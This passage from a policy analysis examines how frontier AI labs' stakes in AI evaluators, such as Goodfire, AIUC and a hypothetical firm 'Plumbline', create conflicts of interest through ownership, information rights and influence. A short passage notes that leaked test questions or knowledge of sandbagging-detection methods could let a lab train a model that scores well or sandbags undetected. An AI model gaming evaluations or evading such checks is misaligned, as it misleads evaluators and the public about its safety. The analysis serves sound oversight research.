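Outsiders can't easily find these ties, even now that Anthropic has filed a prospectus. The prospectus names only two significant shareholders, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent), according to Asianet Newsable. It doesn't individually name tech firms, venture funds or asset managers that own less than 5% and aren't selling shares in the offering.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each in November 2026, which values the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to SmartAsset. An investor could therefore own nearly $75 billion of Anthropic and stay below the 5% threshold. Menlo's $14 billion stake is about 1% of the company.

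The table of Goodfire's investors may therefore be incomplete. B Capital, Wing or another investor could own unreported Anthropic shares. Goodfire is better placed to find out, since it knows its shareholders and can ask them what else they own.

The listing will also make shared ownership less informative. Once ordinary funds can buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market, many people with no particular interest in the lab will own a few through their pensions. A pension fund with a thousandth of its money in Anthropic has little reason to care what Goodfire publishes. A useful disclosure rule would have to cover how much of the lab an investor owns and whether it has any influence over the evaluator.

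### Shares that lab leaders own privately

A personal stake is even harder to trace, because the lab may have no record of it. One example involves the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) against a standard called AIUC-1. It also sells liability insurance to companies that sell or use such agents, in case one fails. The price and availability of the insurance depend on the test results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025).

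Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the individual investors in AIUC's $15 million seed round. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, also reports his investment. Neither account gives the amount, but individuals usually put in small sums. A $500,000 cheque, for example, would have been a thirtieth of the round.

Anthropic gets no shares, votes or profits from Mann's stake in AIUC, but Mann has a financial interest in both companies. Some of the agents that AIUC tests presumably run on Claude, and a good result makes those agents easier to sell, which means more business for Anthropic. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Mann almost certainly has far more to gain from its success than from AIUC's.

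There are good reasons not to overstate this. An individual with a small stake rarely gets a board seat. AIUC also has a commercial reason to be strict that most evaluators lack. If it passes a dangerous agent and then insures it, it may have to pay for the damage. This incentive is weaker if another insurer bears some or all of the losses.

The other example is Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models on quality and other measures. It has tested more than 500 of them, and Latent.Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) calls it "the independent gold standard for AI benchmarking". It received its seed money from Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, two investors who ran a programme for young AI companies called AI Grant. The website of Artificial Analysis lists both men as backers, along with Andrew Ng and Adam D'Angelo. (D'Angelo has also served on OpenAI's board.)

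Friedman and Gross joined Meta in the summer of 2025, soon after Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, a data company that also tests models. Latent.Space doesn't date the seed round, but they probably invested before the move, as ordinary venture investors. If so, and if they kept their shares, their change of jobs meant that people working for a frontier lab owned part of a company that ranks its models. An evaluator that checked for conflicts only when it raised money would have missed this.

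The same thing may have happened at AIUC. Friedman led its seed round through NFDG, his investment firm with Gross, and AIUC announced the round in July 2025, when he was already at Meta. Companies often announce a round after they agree on it, so he may have committed the money before he took the job. Either way, AIUC launched publicly with backers from two competing labs, which makes it harder to argue that it would favour one of them.

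Artificial Analysis has some protection against pressure from its owners. It publishes its methodology, and a lab that thought its model was scored unfairly could rerun many of the tests. But the company still chooses the tests and their weights, and small changes to either can reorder models with similar scores. It discloses its backers, though a visitor who sees only their names might not know which of them had worked for a lab.

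An evaluator's staff can also have personal ties to a lab. Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath helped start DeepMind's interpretability team. Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Labs often pay employees partly in shares, so people who leave to join an evaluator may still own shares in their former employer. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo addressed this when they announced the Series A.

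Shares in a lab held by an evaluator's employees could matter more than who owns the evaluator. Suppose one of Plumbline's researchers used to work at the lab and still has $2 million of its shares, which is most of what she owns. A report that lowered the lab's value by 5% would cost her $100,000. The lab's $1 million stake in Plumbline gives her no comparable reason to hold back. If Plumbline knew about her shares, it could fairly easily keep her off work that involves the lab or ask her to sell them, but it can't do either if it doesn't know.

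### What Anthropic's prospectus can show about its stakes

A prospectus is a poor tool for finding a lab's small stakes in evaluators. A company selling shares has to tell buyers what is material, meaning what could reasonably affect their decision to invest. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures quoted by thezvi, and $4.4 million of Goodfire shares is about 0.003% of that. The stake is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to buy Anthropic's stock, though it may be important to someone relying on Goodfire's judgment. None of thezvi's ten main takeaways from the prospectus concerns Anthropic's holdings in startups.

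Anthropic does discuss the reverse situation, in which other companies own part of it. In passages quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, it describes the three companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns investors that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models over Claude. A startup part-owned by a lab could fairly give its own customers a similar warning.

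Google is particularly hard to fit into any rule about evaluators because it trains frontier models through Google DeepMind and also invests in Anthropic. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, including an initial investment of $10 billion. Asianet Newsable expected Alphabet to own about 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing. That stake would be worth roughly $205 billion if Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion.

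One frontier lab's parent company therefore has a very large financial interest in how another lab's models perform. Suppose Google bought 10% of Plumbline, and Anthropic then hired Plumbline to test Claude. Anthropic would have no direct or personal stake in its evaluator, but Plumbline would have a large shareholder with about $205 billion at stake in Anthropic. Checking only for Anthropic's name among Plumbline's owners would miss that interest.

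## What an investor can learn from an evaluator

A lab that owns part of an evaluator might learn some of its secrets, even if the lab never tries to influence a report. Plumbline, the imaginary testing company, would have many secrets worth learning.

Plumbline's unpublished test questions are probably the most valuable information an investor could get from it. A lab that had them could train a model on the answers, and the model would score well without being any safer. Plumbline's methods matter for a similar reason. If a lab's engineers knew how Plumbline detects sandbagging, they could, perhaps without meaning to, train a model that sandbags in ways Plumbline misses.

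Plumbline would also hold other labs' secrets. It might know of a weakness that a rival lab hasn't fixed. Its staff might have spent weeks testing a rival's unreleased model, so they would know roughly what the model can do and when it is due. A lab that saw only Plumbline's customer list and prices would still learn which rivals are paying for tests, and how much.

How much of this an investor can see depends on company law, the contract it signs when it buys the shares, and its informal contact with the startup.

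### Shareholders' rights under Delaware law

Most American startups that raise venture capital incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder inspect a company's records, however few shares it owns. If Goodfire is a Delaware company, Anthropic's 0.4% stake would have been enough to let it inspect Goodfire's records, unless Anthropic had waived that right.

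Delaware narrowed this right shortly before Anthropic invested. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), which the governor signed on 25 March 2025, added a definition of "books and records". The current text, which Counsel Stack publishes, lists nine types of record, including board minutes, papers the board received in connection with its decisions, and three years of annual financial statements. The rest are mostly formal documents, such as the bylaws and messages sent to shareholders generally.

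A shareholder has to make its demand for records in writing and under oath. It must describe a purpose "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder" and ask only for records specifically related to that purpose. Valuing the shares is a proper purpose, but finding out how a rival's model did on a safety test almost certainly isn't. The company can also black out anything unrelated to the stated purpose and restrict what the shareholder does with the rest.

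Of these records, board papers are the most likely to contain sensitive information about tests. Suppose Plumbline's board has to decide whether to publish a harsh report on a rival lab, and the managers give the board a summary of the findings. A shareholder could ask for that summary to value its shares, because Plumbline might lose a customer over the report. Plumbline could hand over the part about lost sales and black out the findings. The test questions would probably never reach the board.

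Researchers' emails and working files are much harder to get. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) explains that Delaware courts already distinguished formal board materials from directors' emails and from records that never went to the board before the amendment made that distinction firm. A court can now order a company to produce other records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that those specific records are necessary and essential.

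A shareholder can meet that standard. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes a December 2025 case, involving a company called The Affinity Project, in which a magistrate specified additional documents that a shareholder could have for a valuation. But those documents had to serve the valuation, and a valuation seems unlikely to require a list of test questions.

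Directors have much broader access than shareholders. They can examine any corporate record for a purpose reasonably related to their position, and if the company objects, it must prove that the purpose is improper. Deedy Das of Menlo, who sits on Goodfire's board, would have a far stronger legal claim to Goodfire's records than Anthropic does as a shareholder.

### Rights by contract

Investors in startups usually rely on contracts rather than on section 220. Negotiations usually start from model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture capital, according to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*. Stradley Ronon's *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights* advises lawyers to check whether the investor is a fund or a strategic investor (a company with its own business interest in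 the startup).

The NVCA's model *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) reserves most information for "major investors", who own at least a certain number of shares. The model leaves the number blank. According to Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, the threshold exists so that the company has to report in detail to only a handful of investors.

A major investor receives annual accounts within 180 days of the end of the year and quarterly accounts within 45 days of the end of the quarter. Some agreements also require monthly accounts. The company also sends its approved annual budget and a list of its outstanding shares. The investor can visit the offices, examine the books and question the company's officers, but only to monitor its investment.

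An evaluator's accounts can help an investor work out who its customers are. If Plumbline has four customers and its revenue jumps by $5 million shortly before a rival lab releases a model, a lab that reads the quarterly figures could make a decent guess at who paid for the tests.

During an inspection, the company can withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential information. This would protect Plumbline's test questions and its unpublished findings about other labs. The model contains no similar exception for the accounts and budget, so Plumbline would have to be careful about how much it put in them.

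Some investors also get an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote and receives the same papers as the directors. The company can exclude the observer from discussions that would reveal trade secrets, cause competitive harm, or involve a conflict of interest for the investor. A lab's observer at Plumbline would presumably have to leave whenever the board discussed that lab or its rivals, and so could miss most of the meeting.

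The agreement requires investors to keep the information they get confidential and to use it only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. So if Menlo signed these terms, it couldn't pass Goodfire's confidential information to Anthropic merely because it owns shares in both. It could share the information with its own limited partners in the ordinary course of business, as long as it told them to keep it confidential.

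### The exception for competitors

The model allows a startup to deny these rights to its competitors. But this exception doesn't give an evaluator's customers the protection they need from their own competitors.

The contract defines a competitor as anyone in a line of business that the parties write into a blank space. If Plumbline's lawyers write "testing AI models", a lab that only trains models isn't a competitor, and Plumbline would owe it the same information as any other major investor. The lab competes with Plumbline's other customers, but the definition doesn't mention them.

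Anthropic is a borderline case. Because it does its own interpretability research, Goodfire might have been able to treat it as a competitor. But the NVCA's model agreement also has a space for naming an investor that will never count as a competitor, and a lab with good lawyers might ask to be named there. The NVCA advises caution with strategic investors "that may in fact compete".

The exception is weaker still against shared investors. An investment firm with a stake in a competitor doesn't itself count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of that company and can't appoint any of its directors. Menlo owns about 1% of Anthropic, so it would probably keep all its rights as a major investor in Goodfire even if Anthropic were officially Goodfire's competitor.

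### Would a $1 million stake be enough?

A $1 million investment normally wouldn't qualify Anthropic as a major investor in a company of Goodfire's size, because the threshold for that status is meant to exclude small holders. Anthropic supplied about 2% of the money in a round with at least seven investors.

This isn't certain, though, because it depends on the share threshold, which is left blank. In Plumbline's first round, the lead investor bought 1.4 million shares and the lab bought 200,000. The lab would get all the accounts if the threshold were 150,000 shares, but none if it were 500,000. The NVCA notes that companies sometimes set the minimum for financial information at the number of shares held by the smallest venture fund. If Goodfire did this, and one of the funds invested only $1 million, as Anthropic did, Anthropic would have qualified.

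A lab could also negotiate a side letter, a separate agreement between the company and one investor. Strategic investors have more reason than most to want one. The terms of Anthropic's purchase aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it got one.

Under the model, a smaller investor without a side letter can ask once a quarter how many shares of each type exist, which lets it work out what percentage it owns. It also gives up its rights under section 220 until the company lists on a stock market. An investor with 0.4% of Goodfire on these terms would have a legal right to little information beyond those share counts.

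Goodfire's Series A came six months before the NVCA's latest revision, so Anthropic may have signed an agreement with older wording. However, companies typically replace the agreement when they raise more money, and Goodfire raised another round in February 2026.

### What a lab can learn informally

Labs probably learn more from conversations with an evaluator than from their rights as shareholders. These conversations begin during due diligence, before the lab buys a stake. A lab considering an investment in Plumbline will want evidence that the startup's tests work, and the lab's experts can ask very good questions. Plumbline's founders must then decide how much to reveal. The lab can't judge a new way of detecting sandbagging without learning something about it, and its experts will keep that knowledge even if the lab decides not to invest.

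The Anthology Fund puts startups in regular contact with Anthropic after the investment. Besides the meetings with executives, Menlo Ventures promises them dedicated support from the Anthropic staff who help outside developers. This is useful and harmless for most startups, but an evaluator that wanted help with its product would have to explain how the product works to employees of a lab it might test.

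Menlo and Anthropic also share information, according to the minutes of the Washington State Investment Board, which don't specify what kind. They probably exchange views on markets and promising founders, and nothing in the minutes suggests that Menlo passes on a startup's confidential records.

Still, this sort of relationship is hard to police. A Menlo partner who has read Goodfire's budget can draw on it when advising Anthropic without quoting a figure, and may not even remember where the idea came from.

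A lab can also see test questions without owning a stake in Plumbline. Plumbline has to send its questions to a model to test it, and if the model runs on the lab's computers, the lab receives the questions. The same happens if Plumbline uses the lab's model to write questions or grade answers. A contract can forbid the lab from keeping or studying this traffic, but Plumbline would struggle to check that the lab complied. Free credits make the problem slightly worse, because they encourage a startup to run more of its work on one lab's models.

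The table shows what each route would normally give a lab that owned part of Plumbline, assuming terms like those in the NVCA's model.

| Information | Section 220, if not waived | Major investor's rights | Observer at board meetings | Informal contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Almost never | Plumbline can refuse | Unlikely to come up | Yes, if the questions run on the lab's computers |
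| Testing methods | Only what the board saw | Plumbline can refuse | In outline, unless excluded | Some, in due diligence and technical support |
| Findings about rival labs | Only what the board saw, probably redacted | Plumbline can refuse | Possible, unless excluded | Only if someone is indiscreet |
| Rivals' unreleased models | Very unlikely | Plumbline can refuse | Possible, unless excluded | Only if someone is indiscreet |
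| Customers and prices | Partly, from accounts and board papers | Partly, from accounts and budgets | Yes, unless excluded | Often, in due diligence |

### When the investor is also a supplier

The best official evidence about what investors learn from AI companies comes from much larger deals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, according to the FTC, and each also develops its own AI models.

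In January 2025, FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC's announcement said the investors had gained rights to be consulted and some rights of control and exclusivity. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) reports that the partnerships also gave them access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. Tech Monitor gives proprietary data and development methods as examples.

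The FTC staff report is better evidence than rumours from customers, because the FTC used its legal power to study companies' private arrangements. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that the report disclosed details that hadn't been public. The staff described access and the harm it might do to competition, but they didn't assess whether anybody had broken the law. The report represents their views rather than the commission's, and it is unclear how much weight it carries under the Trump administration.

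Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and also supply its computing power, so they learn things about the company that its financial accounts wouldn't show. This is presumably why Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the two companies can see its prices.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic got comparable rights in Goodfire for $1 million. But the FTC's findings suggest checking whether an investor also supplies the evaluator's models. A lab that owned 0.4% of an evaluator and supplied the models the evaluator used every day would learn much more as a supplier than as a shareholder.

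### Meta and Scale AI

The reaction to Meta's investment in Scale AI shows how an evaluator's customers might respond to a lab buying a stake in it. In June 2025 Meta paid around $15 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at more than $29 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). O'Brien (2025) gives the more precise figure of $14.3 billion. Meta's shares carried no votes. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to work on building "superintelligence" and took some employees with him.

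Scale is best known for preparing the data that labs use to train models, but it also sells model evaluation, according to Capital Brief's *Meta completes $22b Scale AI deal, hires CEO Alexandr Wang* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars). Its customers included Google and OpenAI as well as Meta. Scale hires people such as historians and scientists to label complicated material, at up to $100 per item, according to Verdict.

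A lab reveals a lot about its plans when it orders this kind of work. If Google sent Scale thousands of difficult chemistry problems, Scale would know that Google was trying to improve its model's chemistry and roughly where the model was failing. Verdict, citing Reuters, reports that developers feared exposing their strategies to a rival in this way.

Unnamed people told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Çelebi (2025), in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta’s $14.3B stake*, reports that Google had expected to pay Scale $200 million that year and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Google declined to comment. About a week after the deal, Fortune's *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Scale AI Work Following Startup’s Meta Deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale too.

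These reports are about what Meta might see, and they don't show that Meta obtained any confidential information about Google or OpenAI. The customers may also have left for ordinary reasons, such as price or quality, although the timing makes it likely that Meta's investment mattered to Google at least.

The absence of a proven leak is only mildly reassuring. If Meta had learned something useful from Scale, it might have made a slightly better choice of training data for its next model, and no outsider could have traced that choice to Scale. A customer in Google's position couldn't wait for proof, because by then its rival would already have the information.

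Giving Meta no votes did not address this fear, because a shareholder can learn a company's secrets without voting, and Wang already knew many of Scale's when he joined Meta. He also stayed on Scale's board, according to Capital Brief, so a senior Meta employee would have a director's access to its records. One person familiar with the terms told Newcomer (*Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*) that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang.

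Goodfire's experience has been very different. OpenAI took it on as an assessor despite Anthropic's stake. The obvious explanation is that the stake is 0.4% rather than 49%, and that nobody running Goodfire left to work for Anthropic. OpenAI may also have more control over what Goodfire sees, since Goodfire's researchers work within the lab.

The risk of losing customers gives evaluators a strong reason to refuse a large investment from a lab, or at least to limit what the lab can learn, but much less reason to worry about a small one. An evaluator that already gets most of its revenue from one lab might not worry much either way, because it has few other customers to lose.

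### How an evaluator can protect its secrets

The simplest protection is for the lab to waive its information rights when it buys the shares. Plumbline could insist that the lab receive no accounts or budget, appoint no board observer, and give up its inspection rights under section 220. A lab that wants only a small financial interest loses little by agreeing.

Delaware courts are likely to enforce such a waiver against a lab, but not against everyone. Mitchell (2026), in *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, a Court of Chancery decision, allowed a former consultant to inspect some of a company's records even though he had signed a clear waiver. He had received shares through a standard-form option agreement, had no lawyer, hadn't negotiated the clause and wasn't sure what he owned. The court contrasted him with the investors in an earlier case, who were sophisticated, had lawyers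 and were bound by a waiver of a different shareholder right.

A frontier lab resembles those investors more than it resembles the consultant. The gap is more likely to involve individuals. If Plumbline had paid an adviser in shares and he later joined a lab, Plumbline might find that his waiver didn't hold. Even then, he would have to wait for a decision. Keesling made his only valid demand in November 2025 and didn't get a decision until the following August, by which time an AI lab could have released several models.

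After a waiver, a lab can still learn about Plumbline through directors, conversations, and Plumbline's use of the lab's models. A waiver by the lab also doesn't bind a shared investor such as Menlo, whose rights come from its own shares.

Plumbline could close one of these gaps by redefining "competitor" to include any company that trains frontier models and any fund that owns more than a set share of one. This would add only a few words to the contract, but it would be hard to negotiate because Plumbline needs money from large venture funds, which, according to the NVCA, expect to be exempt from the definition.

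Managers could also redact board papers, telling the board that "customer A" has a serious problem with an unreleased model without identifying the customer or describing the problem. But there are only four or five frontier labs, so a director who follows the industry could often guess the name. The board also can't oversee the business properly if it doesn't know what is going on. When Plumbline has to decide whether to publish a report that could cost it a third of its revenue, the directors will want to read the report, and they have a good legal claim to see it. At that point a director with a tie to a lab would have to leave the discussion.

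Plumbline can protect its test questions more easily. It can write new ones for each test, discard them afterwards, and grade the answers with models that run on its own computers. But writing good questions is expensive, and a lab that has seen several sets will still learn what kinds of questions Plumbline asks.

Finally, each company can separate its staff. The lab can have its investment team manage the shares and forbid that team to discuss Plumbline with anyone who trains models. Plumbline can assign different researchers to rival labs and prevent them from reading each other's files. Large accounting and law firms do something similar, but they have thousands of employees. A startup with thirty researchers may have only two who understand a particular technique, and every lab will want those two to work on its evaluations.

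Separation also depends on people staying where they are, but researchers often move between labs and evaluators and take what they know with them. Plumbline could ask its staff to wait six months before joining a lab, but California, where many of these companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

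## How a small shareholder can sway a startup

A lab might affect what an evaluator publishes even if it learns none of the evaluator's secrets. How much it can do so depends on whether the lab controls the evaluator, the lab has influence over it, or the evaluator relies on the lab.

An investor controls Plumbline if it can make a decision even if everyone else objects. It has influence if it can't decide but can change what the people in charge decide. Plumbline depends on anyone who could seriously harm it by leaving, such as a customer whose payments cover a third of its costs. That customer may own no shares and have no vote, but Plumbline's managers will listen when it complains.

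### Votes, vetoes and board seats

Founders and employees normally own common stock. Venture investors buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights, most of them written into the company's charter. Many American startups begin with a model charter, the NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) notes that terms still vary a lot from deal to deal.

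Under the 2023 edition of the model, preferred and common shareholders vote together on ordinary matters, so an investor with 0.4% of the shares has about 0.4% of the votes. But the preferred shareholders also elect one or more directors separately, and only they can remove those directors without cause. The company also needs the preferred shareholders' consent for certain major actions. These often include selling the company or raising more capital, according to Venture Hacks' *Understand protective provisions*.

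Consent usually has to come from the holders of more than half the preferred stock. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* warns that lead investors sometimes insist that this majority include them, which gives them a veto no matter how little preferred stock they own.

Suppose Plumbline has 10 million shares, divided as follows.

| Holder | Type of stock | Shares | Share of the company | Share of the preferred stock |
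|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders | Common | 6,000,000 | 60% | none |
| Employees | Common | 1,000,000 | 10% | none |
| Lead investor | Preferred | 1,500,000 | 15% | 50% |
| Two other funds | Preferred | 1,460,000 | 14.6% | 48.7% |
| AI lab | Preferred | 40,000 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The board has three members: the two founders, one of whom is chief executive, and a partner from the lead investor. The other investors have signed a voting agreement that requires them to vote for the lead investor's candidate. Mosier, of the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, explains that such agreements commonly determine who sits on the board.

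**Blocking a sale.** A sale of Plumbline needs approval from the board, the holders of a majority of all shares, and the holders of more than half the preferred stock. The founders can block a sale because they own 60% of the company. The lead investor can also block one because it owns half the preferred stock.

The lab can't normally block a sale. If the founders and enough of the other investors agree, they can use a "drag-along" clause in the voting agreement to force the lab to go along. Suppose, though, that the lead investor wants to sell and the two other funds refuse. The lead investor has exactly half the preferred stock and needs one more share for a majority, so the lab's 40,000 shares decide the vote. These numbers were chosen to make the lab's shares decisive, but a small shareholder does matter more when the large ones disagree.

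The board decides whether to replace the chief executive, and the lab has no vote on the board. The two founders can make the change together, but the lead investor's director can do it only if the other founder agrees. Some charters also require an investor's director to approve the hiring or firing of executives, which would let the lead investor veto a new chief executive but not choose one.

**Stopping a publication.** Shareholders don't vote on whether Plumbline publishes a report. The chief executive would normally decide, and the board could overrule her. The lead investor's director has one of the board's three votes, so he also needs a founder's support to do this.

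| | Block a sale | Replace the chief executive | Stop a publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, if they agree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lead investor | Yes | Only with a founder's vote | Only with a founder's vote |
| AI lab | Only if the larger investors disagree | No | Not as a shareholder |

The director has a legal duty to Plumbline and all its shareholders, not just to the firm that chose him. If the lead investor also owns part of the lab, this duty forbids him to suppress a harsh report to protect that stake. But he could still oppose the report in good faith because Plumbline might lose its largest customer over it.

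The lab may be able to block the report because it is a customer. OpenAI had that power over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol without owning any part of METR. If Plumbline signed similar terms, the lab could veto publication, which the lead investor can't do even with 15% of the shares and a board seat.

### Rights that don't depend on the size of the stake

An investor can also negotiate rights that have little to do with how many shares it owns, such as the right to appoint a board observer, who can speak at meetings but not vote. With only three directors in the room, an observer who knows a great deal about AI could be very persuasive. If the observer argued that Plumbline's method was unreliable, the directors might not know enough to disagree.

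Corporate investors sometimes also ask to be told first if the startup is for sale. This right of first notice gives the lab time to prepare its own offer. A right of first refusal is much stronger, because it lets the lab buy the company by matching another bidder's price.

A right of first refusal would discourage other bidders, who might spend months examining Plumbline only for the lab to buy it at the price they offered. That would make the lab the most likely buyer, so the founders, who might expect most of their wealth to come from a sale, would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

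Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has an observer or a first right to buy at Goodfire.

### Influence without votes

A lab can also influence a startup by deciding whether to invest again. Early investors often have a right to buy shares in later rounds. Gesmer Updegrove lists this right among the standard terms of an investors' rights agreement. If Plumbline raised another $50 million, the lab would have to buy 0.4% of the new shares, for $200,000, to keep its percentage.

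Plumbline could easily find $200,000 elsewhere. The greater risk is that new investors would wonder why a shareholder that understands AI and already knows the company didn't buy more shares. The NVCA's model charter includes an optional "pay-to-play" clause that penalises investors who don't invest enough in certain later rounds by converting some or all of their preferred stock into common stock.

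Still, a lab has many reasons not to invest that are unrelated to the startup's quality, and other investors know this. Goodfire's Series B went well even though Anthropic probably didn't invest in it. A lab's absence would presumably hurt Plumbline more if it were struggling to raise money.

Other forms of influence don't require shares at all:

- **Early access to models.** A lab can give or refuse this to any evaluator.
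- **Free credits.** These are worth too little to make Plumbline bury a report.
- **Endorsements.** Dario Amodei could have praised Goodfire without buying shares, although praise is more convincing from someone who has also paid for a stake.
- **Hiring.** A lab could do far more damage by hiring Plumbline's few specialists than by selling its shares.

A lab can also be a potential buyer of a startup without owning shares in it, as OpenAI was when it considered buying Goodfire. So a stake adds a vote, any rights that came with the purchase, and the signal an existing shareholder sends by not investing again. Any important supplier or customer could influence the startup in the other ways without owning shares.

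### What the shares added in Cursor's case

Cursor, an AI coding tool rather than an evaluator, is a good test of how much shares add to a lab's power over a startup. McKay reports in *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE* that the OpenAI Startup Fund led an $8 million seed round in Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Anysphere also went through OpenAI's accelerator in 2023, according to Contrary Research, and built OpenAI's models into its product.

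OpenAI was an important supplier to Cursor when the company was very young, and a fund bearing OpenAI's name owned part of it. By November 2025, when Cursor raised $2.3 billion, its investors also included Google and Nvidia, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025).

In April 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the rival Grok models, got an option to buy Cursor. It exercised the option in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, and completed the purchase on 14 August. If OpenAI wanted to prevent the sale, the fund's early investment evidently didn't enable it to. The fund may even have welcomed the deal, because it would profit from any shares it still held.

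On 28 August OpenAI said it would provide no future models to Cursor and would stop supplying existing ones, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

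OpenAI's power to do this came from its supply contract, not from any shares it held. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

Cursor could have survived the loss. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Developers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, although *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) notes that this wouldn't have worked for autocomplete and several other features.

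Even so, Truell was unhappy. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business".

OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. When 12 November came, it extended Cursor's access without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. Grok Build now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*).

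OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for how customers use its models and their outputs. OpenAI may have won these by threatening to leave, or it may have decided it wanted the business. It hasn't explained the reversal, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

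The shares therefore did not visibly add to OpenAI's power in 2026. They may have mattered more early on, when a seed investor's advice carries weight and Cursor had fewer alternatives, but no public evidence shows how the fund used its position.

An evaluator would be much more vulnerable than Cursor was. If a coding tool loses access to GPT, its users can switch to Claude, but a company whose job is to test GPT has no substitute. If it depends on early access, even a delay of a few weeks could make its report useless.

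### Does a stake below 1% give a lab any say?

A lab could reasonably object that a shareholder with less than 1% of a company has no say in how it is run. The Plumbline example mostly supports this, since the lab's vote matters only if the investors split in an unlikely way.

A lab may negotiate special rights along with its shares. A seat for a board observer or a right of first refusal would give it the same influence with a 0.4% stake as with a 4% stake. A startup that badly wants a famous lab among its investors might agree to such rights even in return for a small investment.

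It also treats the lab as only a shareholder. Plumbline's managers would think about the lab's models, contracts and standing in the industry when dealing with it, and would have little reason to worry about its vote. Selling the shares would therefore remove very little of the lab's influence. A rule that made labs sell their small stakes but let them cancel an evaluator's access after a bad report would leave the main problem in place.

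### Limiting a lab's influence

The simplest remedy is for the lab to buy non-voting shares. With a 0.4% stake, the lab gives up very little by doing this, and it can never cast the deciding vote. But it keeps its other sources of influence, and customers left Scale AI even though Meta's 49% stake carried no votes.

Plumbline should also refuse the lab an observer seat and any first right to buy the company. A lab that only wants to support safety research doesn't need either. If Plumbline came up for sale, the lab could still make an offer on the same terms as anyone else.

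The right to invest in later rounds is a harder case, because Plumbline may want the money. The lab could give up this right, and both companies could announce that the investment is a one-off. New investors would then have no reason to see the lab's absence from the next round as a bad sign.

These measures deal with the shares, but Plumbline also needs publication rights in its testing contract to protect its reports, whether or not the lab owns part of Plumbline. The contract could let the lab read a draft and correct factual errors within, say, two weeks. The lab could ask Plumbline to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not conclusions the lab disliked, and Plumbline could tell readers that it had removed something at the lab's request. If the two disagreed about a passage, an outside expert could decide.

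The contract should also protect Plumbline's access to the models. Cursor got about eleven weeks' notice, the most its contract provided for. Plumbline could ask for longer notice and for a promise that the lab won't end or reduce access because of a finding. That promise would be hard to enforce, since a lab can nearly always give another reason for cutting access, such as security or cost. A fixed term would help more. If the lab had to provide access for three years, Plumbline could publish several reports before worrying about renewal.

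## When a stake is a conflict of interest

A lab's stake in an evaluator can be a conflict of interest even if nobody ever softens a report. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article for doctors, gave what has become the standard definition. It defines a conflict as a set of conditions that tend to let a secondary interest unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary interest.

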